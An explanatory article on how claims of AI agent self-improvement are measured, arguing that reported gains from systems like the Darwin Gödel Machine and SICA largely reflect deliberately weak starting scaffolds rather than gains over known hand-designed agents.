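# Starting agents and baselines in claims that AI agents improved themselves

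## What is compared when an agent is said to improve itself

A self-improving agent is a program built around a language model that changes its own code, instructions or tools to do better at some kind of task, most often programming. The idea is older than language models. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it from I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 of machines that could design more capable successors, to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward.

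In practice nobody can supply such proofs for a system that contains a language model, so researchers use tests instead. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite its own code, scored each new version on programming tasks, and reported that the share of tasks solved on one coding benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Without a proof, the evidence for self-improvement is the difference between two scores, which depends on the starting score as much as on the final one.

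### The agent and its scaffold

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps no record of earlier calls. To repair a bug in a software project, it needs a program that shows it the files, runs the commands it outputs, returns the results and decides when to stop. This program is the scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a harness. An agent is the model and the scaffold together. Ren and colleagues write this as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that routes and constrains the work. Information the agent holds only during one task, such as the conversation so far, is not part of θ or Σ because it disappears when the task ends.

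Either θ or Σ can change. Changing θ means training the model, which takes a great deal of computation. Changing the scaffold, Σ, means editing text and ordinary code, which a language model with access to files can do itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the model frozen and let the agent edit only its scaffold.

The agent's first scaffold contained only a prompt and two tools, a command shell and a file editor. The prompt gave the location of the code, a description of the problem and the project's testing framework. The editor could only display or overwrite a whole file, so a model that used it to correct one line had to write out every other line again. Later versions of the agent could view a range of lines and replace a single string. The agent solved more tasks, although the underlying model stayed the same.

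### The loop, step by step

The starting agent is the agent a run begins with. Papers also call it the seed, base or initial agent. Zhang and colleagues' program first runs this agent on a set of benchmark tasks, records the share it solves, and adds it to an archive of agents as the first member.

Each round then opens with the choice of a parent from the archive. The program draws the parent at random, with weights that favour agents with high scores and agents that have so far produced few working offspring. For an agent with score α (as a fraction) and n working offspring, the weight is

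w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has offspring. Once the better agent has four working offspring, the ratio drops to about two. Every agent that scores below 100% has some chance of becoming a parent, so the search can return to a version that looked unpromising.

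Next, a separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, which includes what the parent tried, the change it submitted, and the official tests and their results. The model must propose one improvement to the agent's general ability, not a fix specific to that task, and write it as a request that a software engineer could carry out. The parent then receives this request as a programming job on its own code, and the modified code is a new agent, its child.

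Testing comes in stages, because a full evaluation costs money. Every child attempts 10 tasks, and if it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. In the runs on the benchmark SWE-bench, a child goes on to 200 tasks if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive. The program discards children that can no longer edit code and keeps all the others, including those that score worse than their parents. It repeats these rounds until it has produced 80 new agents, and the best agent in the archive is then the discovered agent.

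Other loops differ mostly in what they keep. Some always build on the best agent found so far, and others keep only the latest working version. Zhang and colleagues tried both as controls. They also tried a control in which the starting agent writes every modification, so the improved agents never work on their successors. If this control did as well as the full method, the search would still have found a better agent, but not one that was better at improving agents. Even in the full method, the agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, which the researchers wrote.

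The search set consists of the tasks whose scores guide the run. Tasks that the run never touches form the held-out set. One reason to separate them is leakage. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the agent never sees the official tests while it solves a task, but the model that proposes improvements does see them. The researchers read through logs and code changes and found no sign of solutions copied into the agent, though a held-out set is a stronger safeguard.

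Luck also affects an agent's score. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and about 3.5 on 200. A run that makes dozens of agents and reports the one with the highest score is therefore selecting partly for luck. On the Polyglot benchmark, the agent returned by Zhang and colleagues' run solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full set, which includes those 50.

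### Three benchmarks as instruments

Many of the scores in this literature come from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot and Terminal-Bench. In each, the agent does tasks on a computer, automatic tests check whether it succeeded, and the score is the share of tasks it passes.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each made up of a real problem report from an open-source Python project on GitHub and the project's code. The agent has to change the code to fix the problem, often across several files, and official tests that it cannot see then check the result. According to SWE-bench, human annotators reviewed each task for a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it. The public leaderboard mixes different kinds of systems, from a plain loop around a model to ones that produce several solutions and review them.

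Polyglot comes from the makers of aider, a programming assistant that runs in a terminal. They had seven leading models attempt 697 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from the teaching site Exercism, and kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved (aider, 2024). The agent mostly writes a solution in one file. On the public leaderboard, a model gets two attempts. If the first fails, it sees the unit test results before trying again (Epoch AI, *Aider Polyglot*).

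Zhang and colleagues report pass@1 on Polyglot, while the leaderboard reports pass@2, so the figures are not directly comparable. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate with one attempt per task, and pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If an agent had a 30% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, its pass@2 would be 51%. Differences in difficulty between real tasks shrink this gap, while seeing the test results before the second attempt can widen it.

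Terminal-Bench tests agents on a wide range of command-line work, not only fixing code. Its early tasks included building a Linux kernel from source and fitting peaks in a light spectrum whose file used units an analyst would not expect. Each task has its own sealed software environment, a human-verified solution, and tests. According to UK Government BEIS's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which documents a British government implementation, the agent has a single attempt and must pass every test to get credit. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists 80 tasks at the launch in May 2025, 89 in version 2.0 and 66 in version 4.0 of August 2026, so a Terminal-Bench score should be reported with its version number.

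On all three benchmarks, the model can matter more than anything in the scaffold. In December 2024, aider ran ten models on Polyglot with its own scaffold, and they scored between 3.6% and 61.7%. A new scaffold on a strong model can therefore beat an old scaffold on a weak one without being a better scaffold. To compare scaffolds, one needs a same-model comparison, in which both run the same model at the same settings. SWE-bench's maintainers want to rank models, so they run every model through one small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell and which they deliberately don't tune for higher scores. They warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that scaffold are not necessarily comparable.

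### Gain, gap and headroom

The gain is the discovered agent's score minus the starting agent's score. Most headlines about self-improvement report this figure, which compares two agents from the same run. Researchers also compare the discovered agent with a reference agent, which comes from outside the run and is usually designed by hand. The gap is the discovered agent's score minus the reference agent's. For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues used the best open-source agent whose result the benchmark's team had reproduced. For Polyglot, they used aider. They scored both reference agents on the same subsets of tasks as their own agents.

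Headroom is how far the starting agent's score lies below what the same model can reach with a good scaffold. In benchmark design, the word means the gap between today's best scores and 100%, and aider's developers chose hard exercises partly to leave such a gap for future models. An agent's headroom is harder to measure because nobody knows the best scaffold for a given model, so the best one found so far gives only a lower bound.

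Suppose a starting agent solves 25% of a benchmark, the run returns an agent that solves 55%, and a hand-designed reference agent on the same model solves 60%. The gain over the starting agent is 55 − 25 = 30 points, and the gap to the reference agent is 55 − 60 = −5 points. The starting agent was 35 points behind the reference, so the run closed 30/35, or 86%, of the distance.

Suppose the researchers had started from an agent that already solved 50%, and the run had returned the same discovered agent.

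| | Starting agent at 25% | Starting agent at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered agent | 55% | 55% |
| Reference agent | 60% | 60% |
| Gain | 30 points | 5 points |
| Gap | −5 points | −5 points |
| Share of the distance closed | 86% | 50% |

The run produces the same agent in both columns, so a user would have no reason to prefer one over the other. Yet one paper could report that its agent had more than doubled its score, and the other could report an improvement of a tenth. The share of the distance closed is no more reliable, because it also depends on the starting agent. In a real experiment, a better starting agent might lead the search elsewhere, to a higher score or to no gain at all. The example keeps the end point fixed to isolate the arithmetic.

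That arithmetic has a compact form:

gain = gap + (reference score − starting score).

In the left-hand column, the gain is 30 points (30 = −5 + 35). The starting agent was 35 points behind an agent that already existed, and the improved agent was still 5 points behind it, so the whole gain was catching up. In the right-hand column, the starting agent was only 10 points behind, and the gain is correspondingly smaller.

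The discovered agent's lead also depends on which reference agent it is compared with. If the reference were an older hand-designed agent that solved 45%, the same discovered agent would lead by 10 points, although its score and its gain over the starting agent would not change. If the best known scaffold took this model to 65%, the weak start would be 40 points below that score and the strong start 15 points below. The run that gained 30 points from the weak start would then have closed three quarters of its gap, and the run that gained 5 points from the strong start would have closed a third.

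A headline gain therefore conflates whether the loop improved the agent it was given with whether the resulting agent is good by outside standards. The gain, measured on held-out tasks with the model unchanged, is evidence about the first question, but only the gap between the resulting agent and a strong reference agent is evidence about the second. In the left-hand column, the loop greatly improved its starting agent, but the reference agent was still better.

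## Weak starting agents and the size of the reported gain

Two prominent self-improvement runs from 2025 started with agents that solved 20% and 17% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks. Both agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and Anthropic's engineers had already published a simple scaffold that let the model solve 49%. The starting agents therefore fell far short of what the model could do, and the reported gains are about as large as that shortfall.

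### The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent

Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a weak agent. They call it "intentionally lightweight" and say they wanted "a simple starting point from which self-improvement can be clearly demonstrated".

The agent had two tools, an editor that could handle only whole files and a shell that could also work on parts of them. The shell's instructions included an example command for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file, and a model that knows the usual command-line tools can also use the shell to change a single line. So the starting agent could in principle do everything to a file that its successors could, only less conveniently.

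For SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) both solved the tasks and wrote the changes to the agent's code. The scores of 20.0% and 50.0% come from 200 tasks, too many for luck to explain a 30-point difference. For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to write the code changes. The starting agent solved 14.0% of the 50 search tasks, where the gain was 24.0 points, and 14.2% of the full benchmark, where the gain was 16.5 points. Three runs on Polyglot ended at 40.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the loop improves this starting agent reliably.

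### The same scaffolds with other models

Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting agent and the discovered agent with other models, without any further search. Each row below compares the two agents using the same model.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Discovered agent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
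| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

In the discovered agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 9.5 points more of the SWE-bench tasks than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the starting agent it solved one point less. The three models' scores in the starting agent were 19.0%, 20.0% and 23.0%. The standard error near 20% on 200 tasks is about 2.8 points, so all three could have the same underlying success rate there. If models of different ability score alike in one scaffold and far apart in another, the first scaffold is probably holding them back. The 20% then reflects the starting scaffold more than the model.

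The gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also ten points larger than the headline gain, although nobody had improved the agent any further. The newer model had more room to improve on its score with the same starting agent. If Zhang and colleagues had reported only this pair of scores, they could have claimed that their agent tripled its performance.

With the starting agent, the two Claude models already solved about a third of the Polyglot tasks, and the discovered agent added roughly three tasks out of 225. This is probably because an editor that overwrites whole files suits exercises that mostly involve a single file. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. The improvements do carry over on SWE-bench, but the differences on Polyglot are smaller than the standard error, so they support only the claim that the changes did no visible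 harm.

In the Polyglot rows, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) in the unimproved starting agent raises the score by 17.8 points, from 14.2% to 32.0%. That is more than the 16.5 points gained from the whole search, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) already wrote the code changes.

### What the run discovered

Six code changes separate the starting agent from the best agent on SWE-bench. In the order in which the run adopted them:

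1. The agent checks its own answer and tries again, up to three times, if the answer is empty or changes only test files.
2. The editor can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor replaces one exact passage of text, and no longer overwrites the file.
4. If a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, the agent summarises the older part and continues. The starting code had no way to go on from there.
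5. The agent produces up to three candidate solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and asks a model to choose the best.
6. Each new attempt sees the earlier ones with their test results, and the model acts as judge only when the best candidates tie.

Changes 1 and 4 fix oversights that any engineer would correct on noticing them. The other changes are real design ideas, but hand-made agents already used the main ones.

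Anthropic had published its own scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with a prompt, a shell and an editor. Its engineers had tried several ways for the model to specify an edit and found string replacement the most reliable. The model supplies a passage called `old_str` and a replacement called `new_str`, and the editor makes the change only if the old passage occurs exactly once. The discovered editor has the same rule and the same two parameter names. By the end of 2024, other developers were building on Anthropic's design. One example is OpenHands, the hand-designed agent to which Zhang and colleagues compared theirs on SWE-bench. It kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message, according to the blog post *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024).

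Trying several solutions was not new either. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) had built SWE-Search to explore alternative solutions by tree search, because most software agents followed a single line of work and could not go back. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes the company's hand-built agent, which also started from Anthropic's published design. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its main model and OpenAI's o1 as an "ensembler", a model that works on the results of several attempts, and scored 65.4%.

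Anthropic's scaffold is a useful measure of how much room the starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had to improve, because both have the same number of tools and run the same model. Anthropic reported 49% on all 500 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used 200 of them. The two sets seem about equally hard, at least for OpenHands, which scored 53.0% on the full set and 51.0% on the 200. The starting agent was therefore about 29 points behind this public scaffold, and the run gained 30.

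The editor may not account for all of this. Anthropic's engineers also put a lot of work into the wording of the tool descriptions, and their prompt suggests an approach to the task. The agent that Zhang and colleagues' run found on Polyglot had also acquired line-range viewing, string replacement and up to three attempts per task, yet it solved only 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent, a difference within the noise. The agent found on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about double the starting agent's score. A better editor may have been necessary for the large SWE-bench gain, but it was not enough to produce it.

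### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, reported an even larger gain, from 17% to 53%, on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. They called the first version of their system, SICA, a "sophisticated coding agent". A main agent divided each problem among sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning. Every 30 seconds an "overseer", a separate call to a model, checked whether the work had gone off course and could cancel it. The tools were much plainer and let the agent open and close files, overwrite a file, run a shell command and use a calculator. The file tool therefore had the same weakness as the editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

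In each of 15 iterations, the best agent so far writes the next version. "Best" depends on more than the share of tasks solved:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s)).

The score lies between 0 and 1, and cost and time are per problem. Robeyns and colleagues cancelled any attempt that reached five minutes and halved its utility.

They acknowledge that the five-minute limit, and to a lesser degree the cost limit, may have pushed the initial scores below what one would expect from the model, especially on long tasks such as those in SWE-bench. They add that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost, which SWE-bench scores do not usually reflect to the same degree. An agent that spends four minutes writing out a long file can run out of time, so a faster editor can raise its score even if the model's solutions are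 no better. The gain from 17% to 53% therefore reflects both speed and problem solving, and the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

The subset is also small, at 50 tasks, and all of them were used to guide the search. For a score near 50%, the standard error on 50 tasks is about seven percentage points. The run's scores fluctuated accordingly, falling from 44% to 27% in one step, rising to 53% in the next, and ending at 51%. The reported 53% is the highest of 16 scores. Since 53% of 50 tasks is 26.5, the figures must involve some averaging or partial credit.

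Robeyns and colleagues scored every version on three other sets of tasks. The version that reached 53% on SWE-bench scored 94% on a file-editing test, up from 82%, and 67% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, up from 65%. Its score on a test of finding definitions in a codebase was almost unchanged. The largest gain came on SWE-bench, where slow editing and a short time limit would hurt a starting agent most.

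A second run used mathematics and science questions from the benchmarks AIME and GPQA. The starting agent averaged 76% across the two, and the run produced little improvement. There was some room to improve, since o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA at its highest reasoning setting. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude scaffold components meant to induce reasoning interrupt a model that already reasons well. An agent with room to improve may therefore still gain little, because the loop can fail to find what is missing.

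### Starting scores side by side

For comparison with higher starts, Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran several search methods from one starting scaffold, a prompt with a loop that writes a solution, runs the unit tests and retries once. Their own method estimates how good a code change is before running it. Another method was the parent-selection rule of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system judges an agent by the success of all its descendants, because a high-scoring agent can have poor descendants and a low-scoring one good ones (*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2025). Darzi and colleagues did twelve runs per setting and scored the results on held-out tasks.

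| Run | Starting tools | Model solving the tasks | Start | Discovered | Gain (points) | Tasks scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | shell, whole-file editor | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 200, used in the search |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | the same | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 225, including the search set |
| Robeyns and colleagues, SWE-bench | shell, whole-file overwriting, calculator, sub-agents, overseer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), o3-mini for reasoning | 17% | 53% | 36 | 50, used in the search |
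| Darzi and colleagues, own method, Polyglot | write, test, retry once | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 65.2% | 7.8 | 145, held out |
| Darzi and colleagues, Huxley-Gödel rule, Polyglot | the same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 64.0% | 6.6 | 145, held out |
| Darzi and colleagues, own method, Polyglot | the same | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 28.4% | 6.4 | 145, held out |
| Darzi and colleagues, Huxley-Gödel rule, Polyglot | the same | GPT-4o | 22.0% | 25.7% | 3.7 | 145, held out |

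The three large gains came from the runs that began with whole-file editing. The rows also differ in other ways, including model, benchmark, search size and use of held-out tasks, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the starting agent. The two teams' Polyglot scores are not directly comparable, because the scaffold in Darzi and colleagues' runs receives test results before its second try.

A low starting score alone does not show that an agent has much room to improve. In the GPT-4o rows, the agent began at 22.0%, about as low as the one that gained 30 points on SWE-bench, but gained only four to six points. A starting score can be low because the scaffold is poor or because the model is weak for the task, and changes to the scaffold help mainly when the scaffold is the problem.

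Final scores alone are even less informative. Darzi and colleagues cite 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, each on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The runs used different models, and readers cannot calculate the gains without each run's starting score.

### A thought experiment with one broken tool

Suppose a good agent solves 50% of a benchmark. A researcher damages its editor so that it fails on any file longer than a few hundred lines, and 60% of the tasks involve such a file. The agent now fails all of those tasks and still solves half of the rest, or 20% of the benchmark. The researcher then starts a self-improvement loop, which repairs the editor, and the next version solves 50%. The paper reports a gain from 20% to 50%.

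In symbols, if the undamaged agent solves a share g of the tasks and the defect blocks a share b of them regardless of their difficulty, then

starting score = g × (1 − b), and gain after the repair = g × b.

With b = 0.6 the gain is 30 points. If the researcher had damaged the tool so that it failed on only 20% of the tasks, the starting score would have been 40% and the gain 10 points, but the loop would have made the same repair and returned the same agent. The size of the gain therefore measures how much damage the researcher did, and the loop's contribution is finding and repairing that damage.

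That contribution is real, because the loop has to trace a failure to its cause, write working code and confirm the result by testing, and these steps often go wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, and the control that always built on the latest working version ended at 23.0%. The thought experiment therefore does not undermine the claim that the loop can repair itself. But it means one cannot infer how powerful the loop is from the size of the gain, or infer what the loop would do with an agent that has no such defect.

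Rearranging the first formula gives b = 1 − (starting score / discovered score). For the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, b is 60% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), 68% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30% with o3-mini. If a single defect blocked the same tasks for every model, b would be the same for all three. The two Claude values are close enough that one broken tool is a fair approximation, but that explanation is too simple to cover o3-mini as well. Perhaps o3-mini depended less on the editor, or perhaps the discovered scaffold suits it less well because it was developed from Claude's failures.

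Zhang and colleagues could object that their editor was basic rather than broken, and that every improvement looks like the repair of a defect in hindsight. The objection has some merit, since the first engineer to use string replacement also removed a handicap that nobody had noticed. A workable test is to check whether public scaffolds of the time already had the missing feature. If so, the loop caught up with known practice; otherwise, it found something new. String replacement and multiple attempts count as catching up by this test.

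A control experiment would separate the two more directly. Researchers would add a string-replacement editor to the starting agent by hand, measure its score, and run the same loop from there. Any further gain would be improvement beyond the known repair. Zhang and colleagues have published the initial agent's code and its logs on both benchmarks, so other researchers can run this control.

### The case for a minimal start, and its weak points

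Zhang and colleagues say they started with a simple agent because it makes self-improvement easy to demonstrate, and this reasoning is statistically sound. When two agents each solve about half of 200 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about five points if the two sets of results are independent, so a true gain of five points would be hard to distinguish from chance. That gain would equal two standard errors only with about 800 tasks, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), so evaluating one agent on 800 tasks would cost around $4,700. A starting agent with 30 points of room to improve can show a detectable gain at a fraction of that price.

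Researchers can also make a gain easier to detect without using a weak starting agent. Comparing both agents task by task on the same tasks reduces the noise, and so does repeating the run. Darzi and colleagues ran each setting twelve times on cheaper benchmarks. On one of these, a set of short programming problems called HumanEval+, the starting agent already solved 81%, and they could still measure a 2.8-point advantage for their method over a simpler variant, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.0 points. A gain from a weak start shows that the loop can improve some agent, but it is usually more interesting to know whether the loop can improve an agent that someone would want to use.

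The other argument for a bare starting agent is that it has fewer human ideas built in, so the discovered agent's features come from the run. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a human designer's ingenuity limits any agent built by hand. If the researchers had started with an agent that already had string replacement and a judge, nobody could credit the run with either.

Yet their starting agent contained more than its two tools. The published code changes show that the first version already included a function for breaking ties between candidate solutions and a routine for running a project's regression tests, the existing tests that catch newly broken behaviour. The agent's main routine used neither. A later version connected these parts, which the researchers had supplied, when it began to produce several solutions, test them and let a model choose.

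The run also received human advice through the instructions to the model that proposed improvements. This was advice an experienced agent builder would give a new colleague. The instructions recommended general tools over project-specific ones, warned against forcing the agent to use a tool, and noted that the agent easily handles common tools such as file editing and shell commands.

The language models are the largest source of human ideas, because they learned from human text and code, and removing features from the scaffold doesn't remove that knowledge. The matching parameter names in the two editors, `old_str` and `new_str`, may be a trace of it. Claude could have picked them up from published code, or they may just be the obvious names. Either way, starting with a minimal scaffold is only weak evidence that the run's discoveries are independent of earlier human designs.

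## Why a simple starting agent need not be a weak one

An agent is simple if it has little code and few tools, which anyone can check by reading the code. It is weak if it scores far below what the same model reaches in a good scaffold, and checking this requires comparing it with other agents that use that model. Neither property implies the other. The first version of SICA was elaborate but solved only 17% of its SWE-bench tasks under its five-minute limit, while Anthropic's two-tool scaffold solved 49% with the same main model.

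Researchers can therefore use a starting agent with few human ideas built in without beginning 30 points behind. The best-documented candidate is mini-SWE-agent, the short scaffold that SWE-bench's maintainers use to run every model they rank.

### One shell and a loop

The Python class that controls mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines, and roughly another 100 handle the environment in which its commands run. The program opens a list of messages with some general instructions and a description of the task. It then repeats four steps:

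1. The program checks that the run is still within its step and cost limits, and sends the whole list to the model.
2. The model replies with its reasoning and one shell command in a marked block.
3. The program extracts the command and runs it in a new shell.
4. The program adds the output to the list as the next message.

The model reads, searches, edits and tests code only through shell commands. To finish, it issues a command that prints an agreed phrase followed by all its code changes, which become the submitted solution.

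The history is linear, meaning the program only appends to the list and never summarises it, branches it or passes part of it to another agent. The log of a run is therefore exactly what the model received. The mini-swe-agent documentation recommends this design for debugging and as a baseline. The commands are also independent, so if the model changes directory in one command, the next still starts in the original directory. This is slightly inconvenient for the model, but it makes the agent easy to run in sealed containers and on many tasks at once.

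The 100-line figure covers only the loop. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the software at about 9,000 lines of Python, and its repository contains components that the benchmark runs don't need.

### Scores by model and date

When the team launched the ranking on 31 July 2025, the best result was 65%, with Claude Sonnet 4, against about 70% for most of the more elaborate agents (SWE-bench, 2025). Later runs with newer models scored higher. The 2025 figures below come from the copy of the bash-only leaderboard in *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of how strict the benchmark's tests are. The February 2026 figure comes from Willison, and the last one comes from Vals AI, an evaluation company that runs mini-SWE-agent for its own SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

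| Date | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| July 2025 | o3 | 58.4% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 65.0% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, medium reasoning | 74.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 76.8% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

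The scaffold changed little over this period, so most of the rise comes from the models. Settings also affect scores. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 60.0% in a December 2025 run and 70.8%, with high reasoning, in the February 2026 results. The scaffold's second version may account for part of such differences. According to SWE-bench, version 1 extracts the command from the model's text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling. The team also set output randomness to zero for version 1, where the model allowed it, and leaves it at the default for version 2.

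### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two small agents

Both the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent and mini-SWE-agent have been run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ought to allow a direct comparison. The starting agent, which Zhang and colleagues kept deliberately basic, solved 19.0% of its tasks. *SWE-ABS* lists a July 2025 run of mini-SWE-agent at 10.2%. On these figures, the starting agent would score almost twice as high as mini-SWE-agent.

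The 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably not a sound measurement. It places the model below Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 13.2%, and more than 54 points below its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, in the same scaffold. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.2% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a larger hand-designed scaffold from the same research group. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 50.0% for the model in SWE-agent on a random sample of 50 tasks. A failed run or a copying error is a more plausible explanation for the low figure than the model solving about four fifths fewer tasks when it has only a shell.

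With this model, the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent scored 31 to 39 points below SWE-agent, which confirms that the starting agent was weak. SWE-agent is not short, though, so this comparison doesn't show that a short agent would have done better. Better evidence for that comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which scored 29 points higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in the starting agent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.0% on the same 50 tasks in a general-purpose scaffold, 24 points below SWE-agent, so a scaffold can lower a model's score without being minimal.

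Even a reliable score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent would not be directly comparable with the 19.0%, because the two set-ups differ in several ways:

- **Tasks.** Zhang and colleagues scored 200 tasks, and the bash-only leaderboard uses all 500, which probably matters little.
- **Prompt.** Unlike the starting agent's prompt, the one in mini-SWE-agent sets out a way of working and gives example commands.
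- **Limits.** In mini-SWE-agent, a run ends after 250 steps or $3, and each command has 60 seconds. A fair rerun would impose the same step limit, budget and timeout on both agents.
- **Editing.** The starting agent had a whole-file editor beside its shell. In mini-SWE-agent, the model edits through shell commands, and the prompt shows it how to replace text on a single line.

The last difference suggests why an extra tool might lower a score. A model given a dedicated editor will probably use it, even when a shell command would do the job with far less output. Removing the editor and adding a few example commands might have improved Zhang and colleagues' starting agent, although nobody has published that experiment.

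### Which details make a short agent strong

A SWE-bench post about GPT-5 (2025) includes the class and the full benchmark configuration, which show how much of the design is outside the 100 lines.

The class's default prompt tells the model that it is a helpful assistant that can do anything and asks for a single shell command. A comment in the code describes the defaults as the bare minimum for running the agent. On SWE-bench, the team replaces them with a configuration longer than the class itself. It recommends reading the relevant files, writing a script that reproduces the bug, editing the source, running the script again and testing edge cases. It forbids changes to tests and configuration files, and warns the model that a change of directory does not carry over to the next command. Without that warning, a model could run commands in the wrong folder and waste steps working out what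 went wrong.

An agent can lose points for formatting mistakes that have nothing to do with programming. Version 1 of mini-swe-agent accepts exactly one marked command per reply. If a reply contains none or several, the program reports how many it found, repeats the required format, and continues the run. An agent that treated the same mistake as a failed attempt would score lower with any model that sometimes forgets the format. According to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, badly formatted replies and commands that take too long only add a message to the history, while submitting a solution or reaching a limit ends the run.

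Step limits can also make an agent look worse than it is. The SWE-bench team found that the GPT-5 models gained little after about 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept solving tasks until around step 100. A 30-step cap would therefore have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score more than GPT-5's and changed the ranking for reasons unrelated to ability. The 250-step cap hardly affects either.

Long outputs are a particular danger in an agent with a linear history, because everything the model has seen stays in the conversation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent could not continue once a conversation outgrew the model's input limit. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, mini-SWE-agent keeps only the first and last 5,000 and adds a note that gives the number omitted and suggests a narrower search. Its configuration also turns off pagers, which show text one screen at a time and wait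 for a key press, because an agent that never pressed the key would sit idle until the timeout.

These details explain how a short agent can be strong, but the published scores are for the whole configuration, so they don't show how many points each detail adds.

### The same short agent can suit one model and not another

An agent's strength also depends on its model. When SWE-bench's team built its first agents, models would repeat commands that had just failed, treat commands without output as if they had never run, and get the whitespace wrong in their edits. Developers wrote elaborate scaffolds to work around these mistakes. By 2025, AI companies had trained their models to work as agents, and much of that code had become unnecessary.

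The pairs below fit this account. The GPT-4o comparison combines results from *SWE-ABS* and *Satori-SWE*. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, supplies the Claude 4.5 pairs. Vals AI ran the last two pairs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Other scaffold | Lead of mini-SWE-agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | Agentless, 38.8% | −15.6 |
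| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4% | SWE-agent, 76.0% | −7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | OpenHands, 79.0% | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | Claude Code, 85.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | Codex, 76.4% | 6.2 |

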